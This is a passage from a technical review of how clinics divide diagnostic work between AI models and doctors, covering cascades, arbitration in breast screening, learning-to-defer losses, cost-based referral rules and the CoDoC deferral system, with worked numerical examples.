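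That change would turn the sorting layout into one where the machine decides alone. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 images tagged normal. Without a radiologist's reading, the clinics would have missed these, and there may have been others that the radiologists missed too. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 7,700 tagged images with the AI viewer, compared with one in 4,300 without it. These are small numbers of cancers, and the radiologists chose which images to read with AI, but the difference is what one would expect if a "normal" tag made people look less carefully.

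### Independent readings and an arbitrator

In this layout, the junior and the model each diagnose the teacher without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the diagnosis stands and the junior signs it. If they disagree, the senior doctor decides and takes responsibility. All of the senior's time goes to disagreements, so a model that raises many false alarms will quickly use it up. The layout can't catch errors that the junior and the model share, as in the teacher's case, where both answers are "normal" and nobody calls the senior.

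The arbitrator can also reject a correct answer. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. They replaced the second human reader with Google's AI and had 22 specialists, working in pairs, settle the resulting disagreements.

The final results were about as accurate as with two human readers, and human readings fell by 46%. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the researchers estimate that total reading time still fell by about 40%.

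The human reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 9% were still flagged after arbitration. In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They often had a reason, because in 36 of the 84 cases where researchers knew the cancer's position, the AI had failed to mark it correctly. Arbitration also removed most of the false alarms. A clinic that uses this layout has to give its arbitrators some way to tell correct flags from incorrect ones, or it will lose much of the AI's advantage at arbitration.

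The threshold for a flag also needs checking in the clinic. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI silently at 12 London sites. They had set the threshold using mammograms from 2016. On new images, the AI flagged 11–12% of women for recall, while the first human reader recalled 4–5%. The team raised the threshold after about two weeks. In live use, the extra recalls would have gone to the arbitrators.

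### A cascade of models with a person at the end

A cascade can hand a case over more than once. A small model answers first, a larger one takes over if that answer looks doubtful, and a person decides if the system is still too unsure. The small model might read the teacher's file and answer "normal" with high confidence, and then neither the larger model nor a doctor would see her file. Later stages can't catch a confident mistake made at an earlier one, however good they are. Responsibility is the same as for any machine that decides alone, and the expert sees only the cases that neither model settles.

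Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built such a system from language models in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, drawing on the 2022 intermediary. It works as follows:

1. The small model answers a question.
2. One of the models judges whether the answer is correct, and the system records the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no". Even the larger model can do this cheaply, because judging an answer takes far less computing than writing one.
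3. A statistical correction, fitted on 100 questions with known answers, turns this figure into a *confidence*, the estimated chance that the answer is right, and an *uncertainty*, which measures how far that estimate may be off.
4. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a human gets the question. Otherwise the small model's answer stands if its confidence is high enough, and the larger model answers if it isn't.
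5. The larger model's answer stands unless its uncertainty is above a separate threshold, in which case a human decides.

The last step can let an answer stand even when it is probably wrong. Suppose the larger model's answer has only a 40% chance of being right, and the system has estimated that chance precisely. The rule calls a human only when the estimate is uncertain, so the answer stands. In a clinic, a patient may also need a doctor when the error rate is clearly high.

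The system adjusts its three thresholds during use but doesn't change the language models. The confidence threshold starts at 50% and the uncertainty thresholds at 0.05. The system stores each question a human answers, along with the answer, and uses these in batches of ten to move the thresholds in the direction that lowers the "system risk". This score is the sum of the machine's errors, the cost of computing and a penalty of 0.1 for each question sent to a human, which is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake.

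The formula printed for the updates doesn't quite match this definition. It subtracts the expected share of correct machine answers from 1, so a question handed to a human counts as an error and also incurs the charge. Applied literally, the formula would push the system towards never asking a human.

Fanconi and van der Schaar tested the cascade on 1,000 questions from each of four multiple-choice collections, with the answer key standing in for the human expert. They compared it with each model working alone, with its own option to abstain. The cascade had a lower total system risk on two collections of school science questions and on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. (They call this total "regret", but don't compare it with an ideal system.)

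It did not win on MedQA, which consists of questions from US medical board exams, probably because the confidence estimates were poor. In a separate test of how much accuracy the cascade gained for the computing it used, it showed a large benefit on the easy science questions but no clear benefit on either medical collection. The models had one billion and eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Stronger models would answer far more questions correctly, but the cascade would still have to identify which of its answers are wrong.

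### Overseeing, abstaining and learning together

*Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems that combine people and machines into three families, using the example of a dermatologist looking for melanoma. In *human overseeing*, the machine classifies a skin image and the dermatologist accepts or rejects the result. In *learning to abstain*, a rule assigns each image to the machine or the dermatologist. In *learning together*, the machine explains its reasoning, the dermatologist corrects it, and both adapt over time.

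Handover systems and cascades clearly belong to learning to abstain. The intermediary is harder to place. It reverses human overseeing, because the machine checks the person, but it also uses a routing rule to decide when to call the expert. It only partly fits learning together, because it learns from the expert's answers but doesn't explain its own. MASAI's sorting is also hard to place, because the software chose whether one or two radiologists would read each case and never handled a case alone.

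### Matching the layout to the clinic

A clinic usually can't get the largest cut in workload and the fewest missed cases from the same layout. De Vries and colleagues compared 17 layouts on the same women in Aberdeen, partly by simulation. The largest cut was 44%, but that layout missed a cancer that routine reading had found. A more cautious version cut the work by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine reading had found. Adding the extra check on cleared women to the cautious version raised detection by about 10% and still cut the work by up to 31%.

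These figures may not carry over to another clinic. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI working alone. On average, the AI gave a woman with cancer a higher score than a woman without it 89% of the time, but the expected range in a new setting was 73% to 96%. A clinic should therefore test a layout on its own patients before relying on it.

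Legal requirements can rule out a layout regardless of its accuracy. As Kelly and colleagues note, the NHS screening programme requires two human readers, so neither MASAI's single reading nor an AI second reader would comply without a rule change.

| Layout | If experts are scarce | If time is short | If a missed case is very costly | If a person must sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides, machine checks | Good fit if there are enough front-line staff | Good fit if alerts are rare | Good fit if the records are complete | Good fit: the user signs, or the expert after a request |
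| Machine decides, hands over hard cases | Saves the most expert time | Fastest for clear cases | Poor fit without random checks of cleared patients | Poor fit, unless a doctor signs every result |
| Machine sorts by risk | Good fit where two experts now see everyone | Good fit, since most patients need only one reader | Reasonable fit, with the strongest trial evidence | Good fit if one signature is enough |
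| Independent readings, then an arbitrator | Poor fit if the arbitrators are the scarce experts | Slow for disputed cases | Good fit if arbitrators recognise correct flags | Good fit if one signature is enough |
| Small model, large model, then human | Good fit only if the confidence estimates are reliable | Fast for easy questions | Poor fit on the evidence so far | Poor fit, unless a doctor signs every answer |

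## Setting the costs and the decision rule

If the user decides first and the machine checks, the clinic still needs a rule for choosing among the three options. Jarrett and colleagues measure every cost on one scale, where a wrong final diagnosis costs 1 and a right one costs 0. Interrupting the junior doctor costs k_int and calling the senior doctor costs k_req, both fractions of the cost of a wrong diagnosis. If k_req is 0.6, five calls to the senior doctor cost as much as three wrong diagnoses.

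### System risk and the greedy rule

System risk is the expected error of the final decision plus the cost of intervening or requesting. For a single patient, the three options cost:

- **Accept:** 1 minus the model's probability for the user's answer.
- **Intervene:** 1 minus the model's probability for its own best answer, plus k_int.
- **Request:** k_req. There is no term for error, because the expert's answer is the standard.

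The greedy rule picks the option with the lowest cost. Here is the rule applied to two patients at the memory clinic, with k_int at 0.1 and k_req at 0.6.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Model: normal | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Model: mildly impaired | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Model: at risk of dementia | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Junior's diagnosis | Mildly impaired | At risk of dementia |
| Cost of accepting | 0.65 | 0.70 |
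| Cost of intervening | 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55 | 0.64 + 0.1 = 0.74 |
| Cost of requesting | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Choice | Intervene | Request |

With these values, intervening has a lower expected cost than accepting only if the model gives its best answer a probability more than 0.1 higher than the junior's. The intermediary never accepts an answer with a probability below 0.4 and never proposes one below 0.5. If the junior and the model agree on an answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.42, the diagnosis stands, even though the estimated chance of error is 58%. This result, though it looks reckless, follows from setting the cost of the senior's time at 0.6.

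The rule is "greedy" because it minimises the cost for the current patient only. Jarrett and colleagues point out that this is the best policy if the model is already perfect or can't learn any more. Otherwise the expert's answer also helps later patients, so their full method reduces k_req. The rule also calculates the cost of intervening as if the junior adopts the proposal, which real users often don't.

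All of this depends on the model's probabilities, and calibration alone doesn't make them useful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model assigns its best answer a 70% probability for every patient, and that answer is correct for 70% of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the clinic can't use its confidence to choose which patients the senior should see.

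### What a request should cost

If k_req is too high, the intermediary never calls the senior. When the model has no information about a patient and there are three possible diagnoses, a blind guess is wrong two times in three, so under the greedy rule the intermediary never calls if k_req is above 0.67. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) gives the general range for a program that either answers or abstains. With n possible answers, the cost of abstaining should lie between 0 and (n − 1)/n, because above that it is never optimal to abstain.

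Jarrett and colleagues invert the fraction in this limit, printing it as m/(m − 1) for m possible decisions. For three diagnoses that would be 1.5, which is more than the cost of a mistake that is certain to happen, so the greedy rule would never make a request. They evidently meant (m − 1)/m, since the paper's appendix uses 0.6 for three classes, which is two thirds rounded down to one decimal place.

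For an intermediary, the limit is slightly higher, because the user's answer may be poor and replacing it costs k_int. With three diagnoses and k_int at 0.1, requests stop only when k_req passes about 0.73. k_req also has to be larger than k_int. Otherwise, calling the senior would never cost more than interrupting the junior, and the intermediary would have no reason to intervene.

Jarrett and colleagues chose a value near the top of the range because it makes the trade-off interesting to study, so a clinic shouldn't copy it. If a clinic decides that a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as losing ten hours of the senior's time, and a full examination takes one hour, then k_req is 0.1. The intermediary then accepts a diagnosis only if the model gives it a probability of at least 90%, so both patients in the table go to the senior. Ramaswamy and colleagues give a similar example, where the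 cost of abstaining is 0.2, so a program makes a diagnosis when its confidence is at least 80% and otherwise recommends further tests.

Many clinics would find it hard to quantify the harm of a mistake but know exactly how many patients the senior can see. They can set k_req to match that capacity because, as *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes, the cost of abstaining implicitly controls how often a system abstains. If the senior has room for 8 of the 40 patients who come each week, the clinic can run the rule on past patients with different values of k_req and pick the value at which the rule refers 20% of them.

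If the value it finds is 0.4, the clinic is letting diagnoses stand with up to a 40% chance of error because it lacks the capacity for another examination. Few clinics would choose that on purpose, so a value that high is a good argument for more of the senior's time.

### When one mistake is worse than another

So far every mistake has had a weight of 1. To weight mistakes by how much harm they do, the clinic replaces the chance of error with expected harm. It multiplies the probability of each diagnosis the senior might make by the harm of giving the other answer, then adds up the results.

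Suppose that missing a patient at risk of dementia counts as 5 and any other mistake as 1. For the first patient in the table, the three answers then have these expected harms:

- **Normal:** 0.35 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.85
- **Mildly impaired:** 0.55 + 5 × 0.10 = 1.05
- **At risk of dementia:** 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90

Accepting the junior's "mildly impaired" costs 1.05, and proposing "normal" costs 0.95, including the interruption. If asking the senior still costs 0.60, the intermediary now does that. If both kinds of error had cost the same, it would have proposed "normal" to the junior.

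The weights can also change which answer the machine should propose. If the model's probabilities were 0.54, 0.34 and 0.12, "at risk of dementia" would have the lowest expected harm (0.88, compared with 0.94 for "normal"), although it is the least likely of the three at 0.12. A junior who saw that proposal would probably read it as the most likely diagnosis and might tell the patient so. The machine would be safer if it also showed the probabilities, or if it proposed a further test instead of a label.

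Clinicians rarely think in weights, but they can usually name the probability of dementia at which they would want to act. If that probability is *t*, a missed case counts (1 − *t*)/*t* times as much as a false alarm. A threshold of one in six, for example, corresponds to a weight of 5. The weight also changes the limit on k_req. With a weight of 5 and three diagnoses, the most uncertain patient has an expected harm of about 0.91 whichever diagnosis is given, so consulting the senior can be worthwhile for k_req up to that value.

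### The user's answer is evidence

The greedy rule uses the junior's diagnosis only to look up a probability that the model calculated without it. This wastes information, because a diagnosis of "mildly impaired" from a junior who is usually right is evidence that the patient is mildly impaired.

Bayes' rule shows how strong the reason is. Suppose the junior agrees with the senior 80% of the time and spreads mistakes evenly, so that each of the two wrong answers comes up 10% of the time. For the first patient, multiply each of the model's probabilities by the chance that the junior would say "mildly impaired" if that diagnosis were correct:

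- **Normal:** 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055
- **Mildly impaired:** 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.280
- **At risk of dementia:** 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.010

The total is 0.345, and 0.280 is 81% of it, so the probability of "mildly impaired" has risen from 0.35 to about 0.81. Accepting now has an expected cost of only 0.19 and is clearly the best option. The same calculation raises the probability of the second patient's "at risk of dementia" from 0.30 to 0.77, and the intermediary accepts that too. Under the original rule, it would have interrupted someone or used up an examination without good reason both times.

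The effect persists with a much weaker junior. In their main experiments, Jarrett and colleagues simulated users who gave a changed answer half the time. If such a junior's mistakes were evenly spread, the probability of "mildly impaired" would rise to 0.52 for the first patient, and accepting would again have the lowest expected cost.

The intermediary can still disagree with the junior after the update. With the 80% junior, the model's probability for another diagnosis must be more than eight times its probability for the junior's diagnosis before the other diagnosis also has the higher combined probability. If the model gave "normal" 0.90 and "mildly impaired" 0.08, the combined figures would be 0.58 and 0.41, and the intermediary would intervene.

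Real mistakes are unevenly spread, and juniors probably confuse normal patients with mildly impaired ones more often than with those at risk of dementia. The clinic can record this in a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a user gives each answer for each correct diagnosis. If this junior calls 18% of normal patients mildly impaired instead of 10%, the first patient's 0.81 falls to 0.72. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers proposed this way of combining a person's answer with a model's probabilities in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021).

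On pictures with the least added noise, combining the answers reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 4.5 percentage points for the calibrated model alone to 3.1. On pictures with the most noise, it increased the gap from 6.5 to 8.0. Recalibrating the combined probabilities reduced the gap to 2.0 points at the lowest noise level and 3.4 at the highest, so a clinic that combines answers should calibrate again afterwards.

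A confusion matrix also doesn't record how confident the junior was. An answer of "mildly impaired" gets the same weight whether the junior was certain or guessing. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved that combining answers this way generally loses what the person knew about how doubtful the case was. The clinic could recover some of that information by having the junior mark each answer "sure" or "unsure" and keeping a separate matrix for each.

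### When the junior and the model see the same data

The calculation above assumes that the junior's mistakes are independent of the model's, given the correct diagnosis. Otherwise, applying Bayes' rule counts the same evidence twice.

This goes wrong for patients like the retired teacher, whose schooling helps her score well on memory tests. Suppose the model gives "normal" a probability of 70%, mostly because of her scores, and gives the other two diagnoses 25% and 5%. The junior looks at the same scores and says "normal", and Bayes' rule raises the probability of "normal" to about 95%. But if the junior's answer came only from data the model had already used, it added no information, and the probability should still be 70%. A clinic that relied on the 95% figure and set the cost of an examination at 0.1 would accept a diagnosis with a 30% chance of being wrong.

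Better models make this worse, because once a model has extracted everything from the file, a second reader of the same file has nothing to add. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that combining a model's ideal probabilities with the answer of an informative person who sees the same data makes those probabilities worse. They tested this on the image-classification data that Kerrigan and colleagues had used, varying how well calibrated a model was and combining each version with human answers. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination.

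A similar test then used skin lesions, with computer models simulating the humans. When the simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, while the model saw the image, the best-calibrated model gave the best combination. When both used the same image classifier, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated model. Because the humans were simulated, the size of the effect in a clinic is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the theory.

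For the memory clinic, this is a reason to have the junior do what the model can't, such as talking to the teacher's daughter. It is also a reason to get the user's answer first. In learning to defer, a system has to decide whether to hand over a case before it receives the person's answer, so it can't detect when that person has noticed something outside the file. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this limits even the best possible handover rule, and consider combining answers more natural when people have a lot of information that the machine lacks. An intermediary receives the junior's answer before choosing, and can use it if its builder accounts for shared evidence.

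### No free lunch

Asking the junior for a probability too, and combining it with the system's, may not avoid these difficulties. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no formula for combining two well-calibrated opinions is safe in every situation.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which every mistake counts the same. Each party, human or machine, gives a calibrated probability. A strategy is any fixed formula that turns these probabilities into a single yes or no. They call a strategy *reliable* if in every situation it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party. This is a weaker requirement than complementarity, the usual hope, in which the combination does better than either party alone. They prove that every reliable strategy essentially follows the same party every time.

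A reasonable formula can fail. Suppose a junior clinician and a model each estimate the probability of dementia for 35 patients, and the clinic follows whichever is more confident.

| Patients | Junior | Model | Senior's diagnosis | More confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Dementia | Right |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No dementia | Wrong |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No dementia | Wrong |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Dementia | Wrong |

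The junior and the model are both perfectly calibrated. The junior gives 30 patients a 90% probability of dementia, and 27 of them have it. The junior gives the other five a 40% probability, and two of them have it. The same is true of the model. Alone, each diagnoses 30 of the 35 patients correctly. Following whichever is more confident gives only 27 correct diagnoses, and so does averaging their probabilities.

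The junior's 90% estimates are correct on average, but in the three cases where the model's estimate is 40%, none of the patients has dementia. Calibration is measured for each party separately, so we can't infer from it what happens when they disagree.

The theorem has one exception, for a party that is completely certain. A calibrated prediction of exactly 0% or 100% is always right, so the other party can safely defer to it, but 95% confidence isn't enough for a guarantee. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. For example, an intermediary could override a junior who enters "normal" for a patient whom the senior diagnosed with dementia last year.

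The result is about guarantees, so combining opinions may still work in most cases. The clinic could avoid the problem if the opinions were independent, but it can rarely count on that when the junior and the model use the same test results. It could also avoid the problem with data on how the parties behave together. With records like those in the table, the clinic would learn to diagnose dementia only when both estimates are 90%, and would be right about 33 patients instead of 30. An intermediary can collect such records because each request shows it the senior's, the junior's and the model's answers.

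The original greedy rule mostly avoids the problem by taking its probabilities from the model alone, but this means it doesn't use what the junior knows.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies what a decision-maker has to know about an AI to be sure of benefiting from it. In the main model, a person estimates a quantity and can consult an AI, but doesn't know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. If the person did know, any new information from the AI would help. Without that knowledge, the person can still be sure of an improvement if the AI's estimates are at least somewhat related to the truth and the person's and the AI's errors don't tend to go in the same direction.

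If the errors do overlap, improvement is guaranteed only if γ < δ × *N*. Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and *N* is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and *N* is 20%, γ has to be below 0.1. A more skilled person has a smaller *N*, which lowers the limit on γ.

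Byun and Wilder found that people and language models make positively correlated errors on forecasting and social-science questions. Telling the model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Diagnosis may differ, but a junior and a model that both learned from the same kinds of cases could easily share mistakes, so a clinic should measure how much their errors overlap before it relies on their combined answer.

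### When another opinion would change the decision

Under the greedy rule, the senior's answer settles the case, so asking for it removes all risk of error. An ordinary second opinion only shifts the probabilities, so it is worth much less. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of such an opinion equals the expected gain from the decisions it changes, so one that can't change the decision is worth nothing, however well informed it is.

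Suppose a patient has a 40% probability of dementia, and a colleague's opinion would move it to either 25% or 60%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the clinic would call the patient well at 40% and ill at 60%. The opinion would raise the probability to 60% three times in seven, and changing the diagnosis would then cut the chance of error from 60% to 40%, so the opinion is worth about 0.09 of a mistake. If asking costs more than that, the clinic shouldn't ask. If a missed case instead counts five times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for calling the patient ill falls to one in six. The clinic would then call the patient ill at 25%, 40% and 60% alike, so the opinion is worth nothing.

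Shah and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions. For each radiologist, they treated the majority reading of the other four as the truth. They compared readings within each of the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition. When missed disease and false alarms counted equally, readings that added more information to the model's prediction also tended to have more estimated value for the decision, with an average correlation of 0.48. When missed disease counted five times as much, the correlation was about zero. When false alarms counted five times as much, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision in 97% of the cases where model and radiologist disagreed most sharply.

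A clinic that sends the senior every case on which the junior and the model disagree may therefore waste many examinations. The researchers also simulated a clinic able to have a radiologist review 10% of the images, and measured the average gain per image. A correct decision scored 1, except that correctly identifying disease scored 5 when missed cases mattered more.

| How the clinic picks images for review | Equal errors | Missed disease counts five times |
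|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the radiologist's opinion | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| Closest to the decision threshold | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| At random | 0.039 | 0.053 |

Estimating the value of each opinion was clearly better when both kinds of error mattered equally, but it requires data on how radiologists respond. When missed disease mattered more, picking the images closest to the threshold was almost as good. A clinic concerned mainly with missed disease can therefore start with this simpler method, provided it calculates the threshold from its own costs.

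## Training from past expert and user decisions

The decision rules need probabilities, which a clinic that has been open for some years can usually estimate from its records. A complete record holds the patient's data, the junior's diagnosis and the senior's diagnosis. The data and the senior's diagnosis are used to train the model. Comparing the two diagnoses shows how often juniors are wrong, and for which patients.

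Most research on such records concerns learning to defer. Researchers in this area call the person who takes over a case the expert, but the role differs from the senior's in the memory clinic because the doctor who takes over can be wrong and the standard is a confirmed answer, such as a biopsy result.

### One loss for two decisions

A learning-to-defer system has a predictor *h*, which picks a diagnosis, and a deferral rule *r*, which is 1 if the doctor takes the case and 0 if the machine keeps it. Mozannar and Sontag score the two together. For a patient with data *x*, confirmed answer *y* and doctor's answer *m*, the loss is

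(1 − *r*(*x*)) × 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) × 1{*m* ≠ *y*}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The system therefore pays for the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the doctor's mistakes on the rest. A clinic can add a charge for the doctor's time to the second term.

Training software improves a model by making small changes to its parameters that reduce the loss. That doesn't work here, because a small change usually doesn't alter any diagnosis or deferral, so the loss stays the same until it jumps. The loss is also not convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

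### The surrogate on one patient

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. With three diagnoses, the network gives each patient four scores, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns them into shares that add up to 1. The surrogate for one patient is

−ln(share of the correct diagnosis) − 1{*m* = *y*} × ln(share of "defer")

The second term counts only if the doctor was right. Here are the shares for one patient:

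| Option | Score | e to the power of the score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7 | 2.01 | 0.20 |
| Mildly impaired | 1.4 | 4.06 | 0.40 |
| At risk of dementia | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Defer | 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.30 |

If the confirmed answer is "mildly impaired" and the doctor also gave it, the loss is 0.91 + 1.21 = 2.12. Training then raises the scores for both "mildly impaired" and "defer", and raises "defer" about twice as much because its share is smaller. If the doctor was wrong, the loss is 0.91, and training raises the score for "mildly impaired" and lowers all the others, including "defer".

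Over many similar patients these pushes balance out. If 60% of the patients are mildly impaired, 30% are normal and 10% are at risk, and the doctor is right about 75% of the whole group, each option's share settles at its probability divided by 1.75, the sum of all four probabilities. "Mildly impaired" ends up at 0.34 and "defer" at 0.43, so the system defers. That is the right choice because the doctor is right 75% of the time, while answering "mildly impaired" would be right 60% of the time.

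This property, called consistency, means that whatever minimises the surrogate also minimises the original loss. It holds for a model flexible enough to fit any pattern and trained on unlimited records. Mozannar and Sontag showed that an earlier loss, which they adapted from Madras and colleagues, is not consistent. In their test on photographs, a system trained with that loss learned never to defer.

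Joint training can also help when records are limited, as they are in real clinics. On the same kind of photographs, with 2,000 training examples and a simulated person who knew five of the ten categories, the jointly trained system was right 70.1% of the time. A system that trained the predictor and a model of the person separately, then followed whichever was more confident, was right 62.3% of the time.

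Consistency is a much weaker guarantee when the model is simple. In another simulation, the person was good at one of two groups of cases, and the model could only draw straight boundaries. Ideally, such a model would ignore the group the person handles well. Trained with the surrogate as written above, it did no better than the separately trained system. It gained 6.4 percentage points on average only when the researchers dropped the first term for cases the person got right, which let the predictor concentrate on the others. A builder therefore has to tune the weight on that term.

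### Faults found since 2020, and repairs

One fault is underfitting, where the predictor learns its own task poorly, and the formula suggests why. If the doctor is always right, the correct diagnosis's share can't exceed one half, even for a patient whose condition is obvious. With five doctors who are each right 90% of the time, and a separate "defer" option for each, the limit is 1/(1 + 4.5), or about 18%. The signal that teaches the predictor to diagnose therefore weakens as doctors become more accurate or more numerous. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) addresses this by estimating the probabilities of the diagnoses separately from the usefulness of each expert.

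Poor calibration is another problem. In theory, dividing the share the network gives to "defer" by 1 minus that share gives the doctor's accuracy, so a share of 0.43 implies 0.43 / 0.57, or about 75%. But a trained network can give "defer" a share above one half, and a share of 0.6 would imply an accuracy of 150%. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* avoids this by turning each option into a separate yes-or-no question.

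Even a calibrated estimate of a doctor's accuracy can be too coarse for deciding when to defer. Suppose a model diagnoses 75% of both younger and older patients correctly, while a doctor diagnoses 90% of the younger half and 50% of the older half correctly. Estimating the doctor's accuracy at 70% for everyone is correct on average, but a system using that estimate would never defer, and its accuracy would stay at 75%. Deferring only the younger patients would raise it to 82.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a deferral rule can reach the lowest possible error only if it can separate the cases where the person does better than the model from the rest. Giving the rule the model's own probabilities makes this easier, though most systems don't do it.

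In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Mao, Mohri and Zhong address the problem that arises with simple models. If some predictor and deferral rule in the chosen family make no mistakes, training should find them. The 2020 surrogate and its extensions to several experts don't guarantee this, so the paper proposes losses that do.

Newer methods also choose what information the doctor should see. A memory clinic, for example, might have to decide which senior doctor to call and whether to pay for a brain scan first. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows that an obvious method, multiplying a loss for the first choice by a loss for the second, can pick the wrong doctor. Suppose the first doctor has an expected cost of 0.10 without the scan and 0.90 with it, while the second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way.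 The clinic should call the first doctor and skip the scan. With one common choice of loss, the method compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 and picks the second doctor, because the first doctor's score includes the 0.90 for a scan the clinic should skip.

Their own method deals with records in which most scans are missing. It picks one doctor working without extra information as a reference, since every record shows whether that doctor was right. It then estimates how often each other option fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If an option fails 10% of the time in the first situation and 60% in the second, and the reference is wrong about 20% of patients, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. Every record, even one without a scan, helps estimate part of this sum. The method had the lowest average loss at every price tested on two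 collections, one of them for fact-checking. However, the researchers measured that loss on the same development data they used to choose the reference, so the advantage may be smaller on new cases.

### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic AI, because regulators cleared a fixed version or the manufacturer keeps its workings private. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC for this situation. It leaves the AI unchanged and just learns when to ignore its output. They describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), a version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

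For a new image, CoDoC's only input is the AI's confidence score. To fit the deferral rule, a hospital needs the score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed answer for each past case. CoDoC divides these cases into four groups by whether disease was present and whether the clinician reported it, then estimates how the scores are distributed within each group. It uses these distributions to calculate, for every score, how much sensitivity (the share of disease found) and specificity (the share of healthy people cleared) the hospital would gain or lose by following the clinician instead of the AI. It defers to the clinician at scores where the weighted sum of these two changes favours doing so.

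For instance, suppose the AI classifies a narrow band of scores as cancer-free. Of 200 past cancers, 10 fell in this band, and radiologists caught 6 of them. Of 10,000 healthy women, 400 fell in it, and radiologists recalled 40. Deferring cases in this band to radiologists would raise sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.4 points, so a hospital that weights the two equally would defer them.

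CoDoC smooths the curves before choosing cut-offs, because when the data include few cancers, many different cut-offs fit the past cases equally well. In tests, smoothing beat a direct search for cut-offs when there were fewer than 1,000 tuning cases, and the two methods gave nearly identical results with large sets.

| Breast screening test | Clinicians: sensitivity / specificity | AI alone | CoDoC |
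|---|---|---|---|
| UK, double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% |
| UK, double reading, tuned for specificity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US, single reading | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. When tuned for specificity, CoDoC cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply a drop closer to 20%. The US result is less certain because the test set contained only about 30 women with cancer, so a single missed case changes sensitivity by about 3 points.

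For tuberculosis, the researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems, using chest X-rays and laboratory tests from 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but it did not improve the two most accurate ones. To check whether a better rule would have helped those two, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral bands and fit them on the test data itself. This should overstate any benefit, yet there was almost no improvement, so no rule based on the confidence score could have helped them much. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

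All these results come from old records, in which clinicians had read the images without the AI. Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective studies must establish the effect in practice. The MASAI trial doesn't establish this effect, because it tested a different design that sorts cases by risk.

### Patients nobody tested

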